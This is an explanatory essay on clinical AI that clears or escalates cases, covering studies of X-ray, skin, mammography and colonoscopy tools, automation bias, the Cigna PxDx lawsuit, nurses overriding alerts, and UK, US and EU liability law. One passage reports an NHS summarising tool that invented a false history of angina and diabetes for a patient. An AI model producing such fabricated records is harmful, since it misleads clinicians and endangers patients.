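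*Using AI to exclude pathology on xrays*, from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a second study by the same Danish group, which examined whether software makes worse mistakes than radiologists do. The study used X-rays from 1,961 patients at four hospitals. With a cautious threshold, the software missed no more critical findings than the radiologists' reports did. But its mistakes were, on average, more serious for the patient, so counting errors alone would make the software look better than it was. Louis Plesner, who led the research, thought the difference in severity was probably because radiologists take the patient's clinical situation into account.

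Someone also has to decide what "normal" means. An old, healed rib fracture is abnormal, but few patients need to hear about it. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* lists the difficulty of defining "normal" among the obstacles to using such software in the UK, along with the lack of any framework for accountability when the software is wrong.

### Skin lesions in the NHS

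DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, is software that estimates whether a mole or other mark is a cancer, a precancerous growth or harmless, using photographs that staff take through a magnifying lens. In some NHS services, a dermatologist checks the photographs of marks that DERM classifies as harmless. In the most automated version, the service can discharge those patients without a dermatologist checking the photographs.

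In 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, supported using DERM for three years while services collect more evidence. NICE considered the software accurate enough to be useful in the meantime, but found little evidence on how well it works on black or brown skin.

Clinicians have to assess lesions that are outside DERM's scope, such as those under a nail or hidden by a tattoo. These exclusions are sensible, but they mean that accuracy figures describe only the lesions DERM can assess. A photograph of one mole also can't show a melanoma elsewhere on the body, which a dermatologist examining the patient might see.

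A missed melanoma may take months to become obvious. If a service discharges the patient, it will learn of the mistake only if she returns or if someone checks the discharged patients against later cancer diagnoses. Comparing the tool's decision with a dermatologist's on the same day can't replace that check.

### Breast screening with a human reader

The MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial in Sweden has the strongest design of these studies. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms with lower scores, and two read those with the highest.

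A radiologist read every mammogram, so the software cleared nobody on its own. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that AI support cut the number of readings by 44%. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the group with AI support and 262 in the group without it. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive. The other 23 had not spread beyond the milk ducts or lobules, and some cancers of that kind would never have caused harm.

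The trial also followed the women who had a clear result, and Gommers and colleagues reported the findings in 2026. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screen and before the next one is due, so they include cancers that the radiologists missed and some that grew quickly after the screen.

| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
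| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI support, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of less than 20%, so the trial met its target. It did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval also includes increases.

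This is good evidence that software can help decide how many radiologists should read a mammogram, but it doesn't support removing radiologists entirely, because everyone in the trial had at least one human reader. Even a trial this large provides little evidence about rare groups. If a type of cancer made up 5% of the interval cancers, there would be about four cases in one arm of the trial and five in the other, and the software could be twice as likely to miss that type without the trial detecting the difference.

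## Can the clinician who receives an exception deal with it?

Software that passes difficult cases to a clinician makes a service safer only if the clinician decides them well. Long before hospitals had triage software, researchers in other industries argued that automation could make people worse at handling such cases.

### What automation leaves people to do

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers often see human operators as unreliable and try to remove them from the process. But operators keep the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, which usually include watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

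Taking over from a machine requires skills that fade without use, so an operator who has spent years watching one may be a beginner again. Something has probably already gone wrong by the time the operator has to take over, so the operator needs to be more skilled and less busy than usual. Bainbridge also worried that the next generation of operators would lack the experience of the first, who had learned by running plants manually.

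Operators also lose context when a plant is automated. In manually run plants, they might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A person who has to take over suddenly has minimal information to act on. Similarly, a GP who opens an escalated request may know only what is on the screen.

Watching an automated system is even harder. Citing research from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect problems instead, but someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making staff keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If managers installed a computer because it decides better than people do, the operator has no good basis for rejecting any of its decisions.

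This applies to some clinical jobs more than others. A doctor working through an exception queue gets plenty of practice with hard cases and can often take a few minutes over each. Bainbridge thought people working without time pressure could be impressive problem solvers. The argument about watching applies better to a clinician who spot-checks auto-cleared cases. In the invented example of 10,000 cases, 12 of the 8,000 cleared cases were serious, so someone checking 100 of these a day would see a serious one about once every seven working days.

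*The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) used case studies from three fields to identify where these problems persisted. Case studies can show that a problem exists, but researchers need to measure clinicians' work to find out how common it is.

### Colonoscopy in four Polish centres

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors who find adenomas in a larger share of patients prevent more cancers. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) examines whether doctors who regularly used AI became worse at finding adenomas without it.

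In late 2021, four colonoscopy centres in Poland introduced AI software that marks possible growths on the screen. As part of a trial, the software switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre, while the doctors were getting used to the software. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

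| Colonoscopies | Number | Share with an adenoma or cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% is 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Even when using AI, the doctors found growths in a smaller share of patients than before AI was introduced, though that difference could be due to chance.

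This was an observational study, and the two periods differed in more than the use of AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have examined each bowel faster because they were much busier, but the researchers had no data on how long they took. Some of the fall in detection rates could also be regression to the mean, because the two centres with the highest rates at the start had the largest falls.

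The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). This is somewhat reassuring because advanced adenomas are the more worrying growths, but there were too few to rule out a meaningful change.

"Deskilling" may also be the wrong word for what happened. Budzyń and colleagues argued that the passage of time did not explain the result, because such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much over so short a period. The same reasoning makes a loss of ability less plausible. Their other suggestion, that doctors became less motivated and focused when they worked without AI, fits a three-month change better. If that is right, the remedy might be to change how doctors use the software, since extra training would do little for doctors who still have the skill. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the finding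 needs confirmation and that there is no established solution to deskilling.

### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Budzyń and colleagues cite two relevant experiments, which they describe as early-stage work that still needs confirmation in real clinics. In one, doctors moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy when AI was helping them look for growths. In the other, doctors reading mammograms were significantly worse at detecting cancer when they expected AI support.

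On average, AI support seems to help. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials showed that AI raised the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. Part of that gain may be illusory if using AI had made the same doctors worse at the colonoscopies they did without it, as the Polish results suggest.

An average benefit can hide harm in exactly the cases that become exceptions. Let p be the share of cases in which the software's advice is right, a the clinician's accuracy when the advice is right, and b the clinician's accuracy when it is wrong. Then:

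overall accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·b

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clinician is right 85% of the time when working alone, 98% with correct advice from the software, and 40% with wrong advice. For routine cases the software is right 95% of the time, so the clinician's accuracy with advice is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 40%, or about 95%. For the difficult cases in the exception queue, the software is right only 60% of the time, so the clinician's accuracy falls to about 75%, which is worse than working alone. With these numbers, the advice helps only if it is right more than about 78% of the time.

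The experiments on attention do not give a value for b, so a hospital would need to measure it on its own cases. One precaution is to ask clinicians to record their own view of an escalated case before they see the software's output. This takes longer and loses some of the benefit when the software is right. Budzyń and colleagues mention such "cognitive forcing techniques" as a topic for future studies. Adding an explanation may not help, since Strong and colleagues' review found that some styles of explanation made the software's output seem more certain than it was.

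### A false diagnosis that a reviewer had noticed

A reviewer can also spot the mistake and still not stop it. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy man in his mid-twenties in London who received an invitation to diabetic eye screening, though he did not have diabetes. The next day, at a blood test he had already booked, a nurse questioned the diagnosis and they looked at his records together.

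The man had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis. His GP practice used Annie, an Anima Health tool that drafts summaries of incoming documents. The summary in his record described chest pain and shortness of breath, attributed them to likely angina, and listed type 2 diabetes along with drugs and doses. It did not mention tonsillitis. It gave the source as "Health Hospital" on "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

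Matthew Noble, a doctor speaking for the NHS, called this a "one-off case of human error". He said a medical summariser, the member of staff who checked the draft, had noticed the mistake and begun correcting it, but was then distracted and saved the original version. Noble also said a human reviews every document before the practice files it or acts on it. Anima Health did not answer Nolan's questions.

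Noble's account is probably right about the last step, because a person did save the wrong version. But calling the whole event "human error" leaves out that the software invented a patient history and that staff could save the false draft even after someone had started to correct it. The reviewer did not believe the summary, so automation bias doesn't explain the case either. The safeguard failed because of an interruption, which is ordinary in a GP practice. In 1983 Bainbridge was already citing advice on designing displays for operators interrupted partway through a task.

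A better design might delete the first draft once someone edits it, or ask for confirmation before filing a version a reviewer has changed. A simple check of the sender's address against a list of real hospitals would also have caught this summary, but not one with a believable address.

The claim that the error was a "one-off" is harder to assess. A practice could support it by comparing a sample of its other summaries with the original documents, but Noble mentioned no such check. This failure came to light because the patient knew his own history and had an appointment the next day. Another NHS worker told Nolan that many elderly or less literate patients might not know there was a problem. The worker also thought such human mistakes were "fairly inevitable" if a system produced completely inaccurate summaries. Blaming the summariser alone would be what researchers call a moral crumple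 zone, in which a person with little control over a system takes the blame for its failure.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

In London a person read the draft, but a lawsuit against the US health insurer Cigna is about whether doctors who signed off decisions had reviewed anything at all. Cigna uses a process called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") to decide whether some treatments were medically necessary and therefore whether to pay for them. These decisions are about payment rather than triage, but they raise the same question of what counts as human review.

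In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had used this method to deny over 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, and patients sued. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, Cigna asked the court to dismiss the case, calling the ProPublica report "misleading and inflammatory" and saying that the lawsuits were based on a misunderstanding of PxDx.

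The main ruling so far is the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from the US District Court for the Eastern District of California. In such a ruling, a judge mostly assumes the patients' allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal claim. Courthouse News explained that this does not decide who is right.

| Question | What the patients allege | What Cigna says | What the court decided |
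|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the decision? | The software, while doctors sign off batches of refusals | Its doctors review claims and approve or refuse them | The software does, if the allegations are true |
| How long do doctors spend? | 1.2 seconds per request, on average | It denies the allegation | Nothing yet |
| Did PxDx handle these patients' claims? | Yes, for all six | Not for three of them | Not for those three |
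| Did Cigna wrongly refuse payment? | Yes | It denies breaking federal benefits law | Nothing yet, because the patients had not cited specific terms entitling them to payment |

The allegations are assumed to be true except in the third row, where Cigna had submitted evidence. One of its medical officers said that every PxDx refusal produces a particular letter and that no such letters existed for these three patients. The patients offered no contrary evidence.

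The judge was most critical of how Cigna read its own insurance plans, which required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary. In his view, Cigna read them as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He ruled that this reading conflicted with the plain language of the plans and allowed part of the case to continue. California law also says that only a licensed professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary. Taking the 1.2-second figure as true, the judge doubted that doctors working at that speed could even oversee the software.

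In its formal answer in May, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". It said it had used PxDx to help pay for common, low-cost tests and treatments, and to judge whether some services were necessary. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed the same month, the patients said that Cigna's doctors used PxDx to refuse thousands of claims "without meaningful medical review". Both sides agree that doctors took part, but they dispute what the doctors did.

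A doctor might need only a second or so to confirm that a billing code matches a list. But then the people who wrote the list are effectively making the decision, and a company that promises a doctor's judgement should not describe that decision as the doctor's. A triage tool that lets a receptionist accept three suggestions with one click has the same weakness, unless the service checks whether anyone reads the suggestions.

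### What nurses say about overriding alerts

Many clinicians are formally allowed to override software but find it difficult in practice. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a case involving Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada. An AI system flagged an elderly patient with very low blood pressure for possible sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw that the patient had a dialysis catheter, which meant her kidneys were failing and extra fluid could end up in her lungs.

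Hart warned the charge nurse, who told him to give the fluids anyway, and he refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered a drug to raise the patient's blood pressure instead. Hart had the relevant information and was willing to disagree, but the argument might have ended differently if no doctor had been nearby. The hospital would not discuss the case and said that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement.

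At UC Davis Health in California, nurses on a bone marrow transplant unit received alerts from BioButton, a sensor worn on the patient's chest. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, said the alerts reported changes in vital signs without enough detail to act on. She often investigated alerts that led nowhere. The hospital tested the device for about a year and then dropped it because it offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

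Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at another Californian hospital, estimated that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to assess every alert, which takes them away from patients they already know are at high risk. That false alarm rate may be acceptable for a dangerous condition, since the true alerts may save lives, but it depends on how many alerts there are and who looks after the other patients in the meantime. Mitchell's employer, Kaiser Permanente, said that care teams make the decisions and that it tests and monitors its systems continuously.

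Checking can also use up some of the time that automation saves. At Mount Sinai in New York, an AI agent called Sofiya phones patients before heart procedures. The head of the unit said it had saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months. A nurse told the city council that nurses still had to check its work. The article reporting these claims doesn't say whether the time spent checking was subtracted from the 200 hours.

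The interviews were with a few nurses, some of them active in unions that have campaigned on staffing and AI, so they can't show how often alerts are wrong or how often nurses give in to them. The nurses said they were not against technology and would welcome well-tested tools.

### What real review requires

A reviewer first needs enough time for each case. In the 10,000-case example, clinicians would need 100 hours to spend three minutes on each of the 2,000 cases the software sent them. Cigna's doctors allegedly spent the same total time on 300,000 requests. Managers may underestimate the time needed if they use the average time per case from before automation, because that average included many easy cases the software now clears.

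The reviewer should also know why the case was sent to them. If the patient left questions blank, a phone call may be enough to get the answers. If the software gave a low confidence score, a clinician needs to make a fresh judgement. If the problem is outside the software's scope, the patient may need a different service. Bainbridge argued that when people must check a computer's decisions, the computer should use methods and work at a speed they can follow, even if this is technically less efficient.

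A reviewer needs the original information as well as the summary, because part of the job is to find errors in the summary. To check Annie's draft, a reviewer needs the hospital's original letter. Checking a triage decision requires the patient's own words and medical history, and sometimes speaking to or examining the patient. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy professor at Berkeley, told Scientific American that models will never have all the information clinicians have, such as how a patient walks or answers questions.

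Authority to disagree has to include a quick way to settle disputes, so that a nurse like Hart can call a doctor without relying on one overhearing. A service can also record how often reviewers reject the software's suggestions. If they almost never do, the software may be very accurate, or the reviewers may be approving its suggestions without checking them. A second clinician could find out by judging a sample of cases without seeing the software's suggestion or the reviewer's decision. Planting errors to keep reviewers alert is riskier. Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing a computer's failures would make operators stop trusting it.

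Finally, the queue needs a limit. A clinician who spends five hours a day on review and three minutes on each case can handle 100 cases. If 110 arrive each day, 200 will be waiting after 20 working days, and a new case will wait about two days unless someone moves it forward. The service should decide in advance what happens when the queue reaches, say, 50 cases. It could bring in a second clinician or direct new patients to the phone, if someone is there to answer. Without extra staff or fewer cases, a limit mostly pressures the reviewer to rush.

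## Who is blamed, and who is liable, when an exception harms a patient?

When an exception harms a patient, a clinician may be morally blamed, held legally liable, or both, even if they lacked the time, information or authority to deal with it. Sometimes nobody is blamed or held liable for the harm.

### Four accounts of misplaced responsibility

In a 1980 article about public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a government decision that nobody seems responsible for the result. England's 2013 breast screening specification is a good example, because none of the three national bodies involved could establish how it had been approved. In principle, good records would solve much of this problem by showing who did what.

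Records would not solve the responsibility gap, which the philosopher Andreas Matthias described in 2004. People are normally responsible for things they can foresee and control. Matthias argued that a machine that learns from experience may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted or prevented, so blaming either would be unfair. The unknown queue in Spokane created no such gap, because its software looked up fixed matches that people had chosen. The argument applies better to a model that clears a patient for reasons nobody can reconstruct. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite a conclusion by the York safety researcher Ibrahim Habli and others that nobody involved in AI-assisted care "robustly" meets the traditional conditions for moral accountability.

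The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish studied cases where people blame the wrong person. She called this pattern a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator, such as the summariser who saved Annie's false diagnosis in London, takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the machine and its makers.

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, apply a similar idea to the law. They argue that clinicians risk absorbing legal responsibility as a heat sink absorbs heat. Tom Lawton, who runs clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, declared himself "a potential liability sink" in the article's statement of interests. In the paper's example, software reads a diabetic patient's coded records and recommends insulin. The doctor can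 accept the recommendation or make her own decision. She may not know that the software is less accurate for some ethnic groups, and its advice may make her doubt her own judgement. Yet NHS England's guidance leaves the final decision with a health professional, who may be legally accountable for it.

Lawton and colleagues compare this doctor to a driver using Tesla's Autopilot, which in many collisions gave up control less than a second before impact. The comparison slightly overstates the problem with clinical software, since a doctor usually has longer to think. It fits better if she has 60 patients to see and the software has given her no reason to spend longer on this one.

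All four accounts can be true of the same case. A supplier, a hospital and a regulator may each contribute to a bad tool, and nobody can explain what it did, but the newspapers name the nurse and her employer settles the claim on the basis that she was negligent. Lawton and colleagues add that clinicians involved in harming a patient can suffer depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress. Learning from the mistake often helps them, but they can't do that if nobody knows why the software made it.

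The article explains how the law could produce liability sinks, but it doesn't measure how often this has happened. Some evidence suggests that clinicians expect it to happen. For *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025) interviewed 40 people at one NHS trust in the West Midlands. Clinicians there felt ultimately liable for what happened to patients while relying on software whose reasoning they could not see. Of the 28 clinicians, only six were doctors and two were nurses. Most of the rest worked in laboratories, so the study provides little evidence about GPs or emergency staff.

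### What if somebody accepted the duty beforehand?

The best reply to Matthias is that people often take responsibility for things they can't predict. A hospital doesn't know which patient a new junior doctor will misdiagnose, but it knows that junior doctors make mistakes, and it makes a consultant answer for those mistakes. Similarly, a hospital that automates thousands of decisions knows that a few will be dangerously wrong, even though it doesn't know which patients will be affected. If a named person has agreed in advance to answer for those cases, it no longer matters that nobody could have predicted the individual error.

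This seems right for cases that software escalates. It is harder to apply when nobody has been told of a problem, and the answer then depends on exactly what the person agreed to do. Suppose a scheduler in Spokane had accepted a duty to deal promptly with every order on her list. The lost orders never reached her list, so she would have done her duty while the psychiatric patient waited for an appointment that nobody had made. Suppose instead that her duty was to confirm each Friday that every patient whose doctor had ordered an appointment now had one. She could fail to do that without receiving any alert, and anyone could see afterwards that she had failed. Assigning duties in advance does close the gap in this case, provided that the duty covers the patients who entered the system rather than the messages it produced.

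It closes less of the gap when the software records a plausible wrong answer. The breathless woman's request was recorded as a cold, so it had an outcome and a Friday check would pass it. A doctor could have a duty to review a sample of cleared requests, but a small sample would probably contain no serious case, as in the invented 10,000-case example. The doctor could do everything she had agreed to do and still miss the woman. The doctor or the practice could explain to the family what the checks were and why they failed, which is a large part of accountability. But the doctor wouldn't deserve blame, because she did nothing wrong, and if the law compensates patients only when someone is at fault, the family may get nothing.

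### How prescribers divided responsibility

LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, asked 136 US clinicians about AI that issues prescriptions without a person reviewing each one. The respondents were 102 physicians, 30 nurse practitioners and four physician assistants, mostly from one university-associated hospital system. Most respondents (86%) already used AI at work.

Few respondents wanted an autonomous prescriber. The most popular use, refilling low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions, had 23.5% support, and support for new prescriptions was 5% or lower. About two-thirds (67.4%) would not permit AI to prescribe unless it escalated low-confidence cases and was calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matched how often it was right. Respondents rated an agent with uncalibrated escalation as less safe than one that never escalated. That makes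 some sense, because people may be less careful if they believe the software will alert them when it is likely to be wrong.

The researchers then described an AI agent whose new prescription caused a serious drug reaction. In two versions, the agent did not report its confidence to the clinician or escalate. In the other two, it did both, and the clinician agreed with the prescription and documented why. In each pair, the agent's confidence was low in one version and high in the other. Respondents rated the responsibility of five parties from 0 to 5: the AI company, the regulator, the health system, the clinician and the patient, who had consented to the use of AI.

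On average, respondents held the three organisations more responsible than the two individuals in all four versions. The difference was least clear when the agent had escalated with low confidence and the clinician had agreed. When the agent had not escalated, respondents held the AI company 0.29 points more responsible if the agent had been confident than if it had been unsure. When the agent had escalated, they held the clinician slightly less responsible (by 0.16 points) if the agent had been confident. They always held patients least responsible, so they evidently did not think that signing a consent form made a patient answerable for the software.

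"Individuals" here means the average of the clinician and the patient, and the patient's low scores pull that average down, so this result doesn't show that clinicians consider themselves less responsible than the organisations. If respondents gave each organisation 3, the clinician 4 and the patient 1, the individuals would average 2.5 and the organisations 3, although the clinician had the highest score. A chart caption in the paper suggests that something like this happened, because it reports that organisations received more responsibility except in the escalated cases.

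LaRocco and colleagues conclude that clinicians accept more liability when software shows its uncertainty. Their evidence is weak because the 0.16-point difference comes from an exploratory comparison, and in both escalated versions the clinician had approved the prescription, which is a good reason to hold her responsible regardless of what the software showed. The researchers acknowledge that they tested the idea only indirectly. They did not test whether clinicians would accept responsibility for escalated cases if they had too little time to review them. In the free-text answers, several respondents objected to taking any liability for AI, and one thought that those who did should be paid for it.

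The survey is more useful for suggesting how liability might be divided by the kind of uncertainty. When the software was uncertain because several drugs were reasonable and the evidence didn't favour one, 71.0% of respondents wanted a summary of the options, and only 15.3% wanted the patient's data with no recommendation. When it was uncertain because it had data on few similar patients, 46.9% wanted no recommendation. LaRocco and colleagues propose that a clinician should generally answer for choosing between reasonable drugs, while the developer should answer if the software acted with too little data on patients like the one being treated. This division is sensible, but both problems can occur with the same patient, and a court would need a record of which one the software had detected.

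### When a radiologist overrides good advice

An invented case makes the legal position easier to follow. A man has a chest X-ray that shows a small lung tumour. In one version, software flags the tumour and the radiologist dismisses the flag. In another, the software classifies the image as normal and the radiologist agrees. In a third, the software loses the X-ray before anyone reads it. In all three versions, doctors find the cancer a year later, when it is much harder to treat.

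A patient suing for negligence must show that someone owed him a duty of care, fell below the required standard and so caused foreseeable harm. The standard for medical professionals in England comes from two cases, *Bolam* and *Bolitho*. A doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what she did and that opinion withstands logical analysis. NHS Resolution, which runs the health service's indemnity schemes, confirmed in guidance updated in September 2026 that these cases still govern claims involving AI, though no court has yet clarified how.

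The radiologist is therefore not negligent just because the software was right. The patient's experts would have to show that no responsible radiologist would have dismissed that flag on that image. The flag still helps the patient, because it proves that the tumour was detectable at the time.

A radiologist might also be blamed for not using the software. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers backed by the Ministry of Justice, published a legal statement on AI harms in July 2026. According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the taskforce thinks a radiologist could face criticism for failing to use a tool that is good at finding tumours. Mondaq's *Doctors bots and the buck* quotes Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, describing a double bind much like the one doctors face under US malpractice law.

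In the United States, a jury may decide whether a doctor is liable, and experiments suggest that disagreeing with software can count against the doctor. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 US adults one of four stories in which a doctor's decision harmed a patient. The software recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. When the software recommended standard care, participants were less likely to hold the doctor liable for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. Doctors who rejected advice to give unusual care and gave standard care instead got no similar protection.

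The radiologist's position is closer to the one tested in a later experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025). Mock jurors judging a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer were more likely to side with the patient if software had detected the abnormality than if the software had missed it too. Telling jurors how often the software was wrong tended to help the radiologist.

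That last result matters because jurors see only the flag that turned out to be right. If only one flag in 20 shows a real tumour, the radiologist may have correctly dismissed the other 19, and nobody sues over those. Reading a short case description alone is also very different from hearing experts argue for a week and then deliberating with other jurors. The experiments have little direct relevance to England, where a judge normally decides negligence claims without a jury.

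### When she accepts bad advice

In the second version, the radiologist agrees with software that has missed the tumour. She may well be negligent if the tumour was plain to see, or if she didn't look. The taskforce considers that professionals risk a negligence finding if they don't oversee a system's output or don't understand the system well enough. NHS Resolution tells clinicians always to check an AI result before making a clinical decision. Clyde & Co go further and advise doctors who use chatbots to write down why they chose the tool, what they asked it and why they agreed with the answer. That is prudent legal advice, but it adds paperwork for doctors who may have had no part in choosing the software.

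The claim against her is weaker if it was reasonable to rely on the software, for example because the tumour was faint and the tool was well tested and had a good record at that hospital. A court could then find that she met the standard of care, and the patient would have to seek compensation from someone else.

The hospital is most likely to be liable. An employer is vicariously liable for an employee's negligence, but this radiologist was not negligent. A hospital can also be negligent in its own right, for example by training staff badly. English law also recognises a non-delegable duty, which a hospital can't pass on to a contractor. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports the taskforce's view that an NHS trust could be liable for a fault in a supplier's diagnostic tool even if the trust had taken every reasonable step to keep patients safe. The trust could then try to recover the money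 from the developer.

Recovering money from the developer may be difficult. Lawton and colleagues point out that the developer's contract may exclude such claims, and that anyone suing the developer directly would have to prove a defect in opaque software, at great expense. It is cheaper to prove that the last clinician to see the image should have looked harder, so clinicians remain attractive to sue even if everyone agrees that the software caused the harm.

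### When nobody saw the X-ray

If the software loses the X-ray, the radiologist has made no decision for a court to judge, and the hospital is vicariously liable only if some other employee was careless. Otherwise, the patient would have to argue that the hospital ran an unsafe system, perhaps because it had no way of noticing that an X-ray had no report. That argument would be strong if the hospital knew that images went missing, as the VA did within days of its launch in Spokane. It would be weaker if the hospital had tested the software properly and this was the first image lost.

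The non-delegable duty may matter most here, since a hospital can breach it without having been careless. But the taskforce was discussing a faulty diagnostic tool, and a court might treat a lost request differently. A patient who can't rely on that duty will find it harder to claim because, as A&O Shearman explain, someone who developed or operated an AI system without fault will generally not be liable to people with whom they have no contract, unless strict liability applies.

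Proving that the loss caused the harm is easier in some cases than in others. The coroner linked Allan Hamilton's death to the delay. For the man with the tumour, experts would have to estimate how much the cancer grew in a year. The taskforce thinks a court could draw inferences in the patient's favour if the hospital failed to keep logs showing where the X-ray went.

American patients face the same difficulty under different rules. Malpractice and product liability are largely matters of state law, and in many states a hospital can be liable for its own failures in running a service as well as for its employees' mistakes. A patient harmed by a lost X-ray would therefore probably bring a claim against the hospital, and might also sue the supplier. The patient would still have to show that the hospital should have had a check in place.

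### Making software a product

Product liability would help the man in either of the last two versions, because he would not have to prove fault. In the UK, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes a producer liable for injury from a defective product, but it was written for physical goods and probably does not cover software supplied on its own. Clyde & Co suggest that an X-ray machine with built-in AI might count as a product while a chatbot might not, so a patient's compensation could depend on whether the AI was built into a device.

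The Medical Protection Society's June 2026 report, *Closing the AI Liability Gap*, centres on liability for harm involving AI. Medical Protection's *“Widening gulf” between AI and the law* (2026) argues that developers are likely to escape the usual rules, so patients will sue the NHS, at taxpayers' expense, or doctors in private practice. In one example from the report, which Pulse quoted, a GP followed AI advice to increase a patient's dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The patient had a haemorrhage and claimed against the GP. The society accepts that the GP was responsible for the prescription but thinks the developer should share the liability. It wants legislation to classify AI systems as products subject to strict liability.

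The society defends doctors, so it has an interest in bringing in other defendants, but its reading of the 1987 Act agrees with the taskforce's. It is also consistent with NHS Resolution's harsher practical forecast that claims are far more likely against the NHS organisation that treated the patient than against a developer.

The government has not yet changed the law, but it is sponsoring a review by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales. The review's consultation, *Product liability*, opened in October 2026, and its provisional proposals include most of what the society asked for. The final report is due in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to act. By October the government had also accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of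 NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). Better regulation could prevent some injuries, but it doesn't by itself give an injured patient someone to sue.

The European Union has moved faster with its revised Product Liability Directive. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to Mondaq's *Is change on the horizon for the UK product liability regime*.

| | England and Wales now | Law Commission's proposals | EU's revised directive |
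|---|---|---|---|
| Is software a product without hardware? | Probably not | Yes, including AI | Yes, including AI |
| Who proves the defect? | The patient | The patient, but a court could presume a defect in exceptionally difficult cases | The patient, but a court can presume a defect or its effect in certain cases |
| When does it apply? | Already in force | Not before Parliament legislates | To products placed on the market after the December 2026 deadline |

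The directive will have a limited effect at first, as the last row shows. Weightmans' *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law* notes that the directive covers only products that reach the market after the deadline, so a hospital using a triage tool it bought in 2024 may remain under the old rules for years. The directive doesn't apply in England and Wales, but CMS's *Product liability reform* reports that Northern Ireland will adopt it. A patient in Belfast could therefore have a claim against a software company where a patient in Liverpool would not.

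Strict liability still requires a defect. If the hospital set up the software wrongly or left a queue unread, the developer could argue that the product itself was safe. A missed tumour does not prove a defect either, because no test finds every tumour, and a court would have to decide how few misses people are entitled to expect. NHS Resolution also warns that present product law may not cover harm that takes years to appear. The Law Commission proposes extending the final deadline for claims to 25 years for latent harm, which could matter to someone whose cancer a program missed.

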